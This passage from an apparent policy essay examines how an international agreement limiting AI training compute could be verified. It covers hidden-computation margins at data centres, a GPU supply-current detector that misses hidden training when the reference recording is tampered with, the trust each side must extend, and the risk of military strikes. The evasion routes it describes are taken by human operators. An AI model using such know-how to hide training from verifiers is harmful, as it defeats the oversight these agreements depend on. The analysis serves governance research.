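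If the margin is 5 per cent of the centre's capacity, the hidden computation could be at most about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. The declared run brings the total to 3.3 × 10²³, so the cluster shows "below the limit". The verifier must also add up the margins from earlier months, because someone who hid 5 per cent every month could complete a forbidden run in about eight months.

The same method fails at a large data centre. With 100,000 chips, 5 per cent of a month's capacity is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirteen times the limit. Verifying the limit there would require a margin below 0.4 per cent, even if the operator declared no training at all. This is a serious weakness, because governments would most want to check the largest centres.

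A verifier could narrow the gap by checking what kind of work the chips are doing as well as how much. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor on one chip's power supply recorded the pattern of current during permitted work as a reference. A program then flagged any other pattern. It detected nearly all hidden training, including training disguised in several ways, and raised few false alarms. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the reference recording, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson used a small model and did not test disguises adapted to the detector.

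Even if everything worked, each side would have to take several things on trust:

| | The host must trust that | The verifier must trust that |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The meter and the sealed cluster contain no hidden transmitter | The host has not tampered with them or brought in power by another route |
| People | The inspectors will not describe the hall to their governments | The host has not hidden chips from the inspectors |
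| Records | The program reveals nothing except the result | The jobs that nobody reran also took place as the log describes |
| Consequences | Nobody will use "not proven" as an excuse to attack | The host has no secret data centre elsewhere |

The host would keep its privacy only as long as the answer was "below the limit". If the answer was "not proven", the verifier would want to question engineers and search the building, and the host would have to expose its secrets or look guilty.

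An agreement made soon would probably depend on people more than on machines. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the methods closest to ready, and expect that hosts could evade the technical ones until research improves them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that low-tech methods would be critical in the near future. These methods expose staff most. The same report recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, a precaution that needs no new technology and would reduce the unrelated information inspectors see.

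### If a party is willing to attack

The strongest objection to all these measures is that confidentiality does little to stop a government prepared to bomb the site anyway. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025), and the United States, a member of the Board, did not need a leak to find Fordow. In a statement published by Iran Watch, Russia pointed out that the bombed sites had contained the Agency's equipment and said the attackers had used the safeguards system. A government willing to bomb such sites could also break a promise not to attack, or treat a result of "not proven" as a reason to strike.

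One reply is that even a willing attacker needs to know where the target is. Better confidentiality would not have saved Fordow, but it could protect the missing uranium, or a small cluster of chips in an ordinary building, because their locations are still secret. The yes-or-no method helps here because it hides the location from a hostile government that has a right to the results. This reply fails for large data centres, which anyone with satellite images can find.

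Another reply is Baker's example of the two superpowers, which told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The example is reassuring about an agreement between the United States and China, because both could retaliate, but much less reassuring for a small state that hosts other countries' data centres.

An AI agreement could also discourage attacks by having each side inspect the other. American inspectors might work in Chinese data centres while Chinese inspectors worked in American ones. If either government bombed the other's sites, it would no longer be able to monitor the other's AI work when it most needed to know what remained. Iran had no such protection because it had no inspectors in Israel or the United States to withdraw.

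Finally, the parties can keep inspection separate from the use of force. Baker and colleagues note that knowing where AI clusters are could help with enforcement as well as verification. For methods that serve both purposes, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal risks leaking sensitive information, but consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. Their draft does not separate inspection from force. If its leading governments learned only whether a country had complied, they would have less information for choosing targets, but they would have to trust someone else's judgement before acting against a violation.
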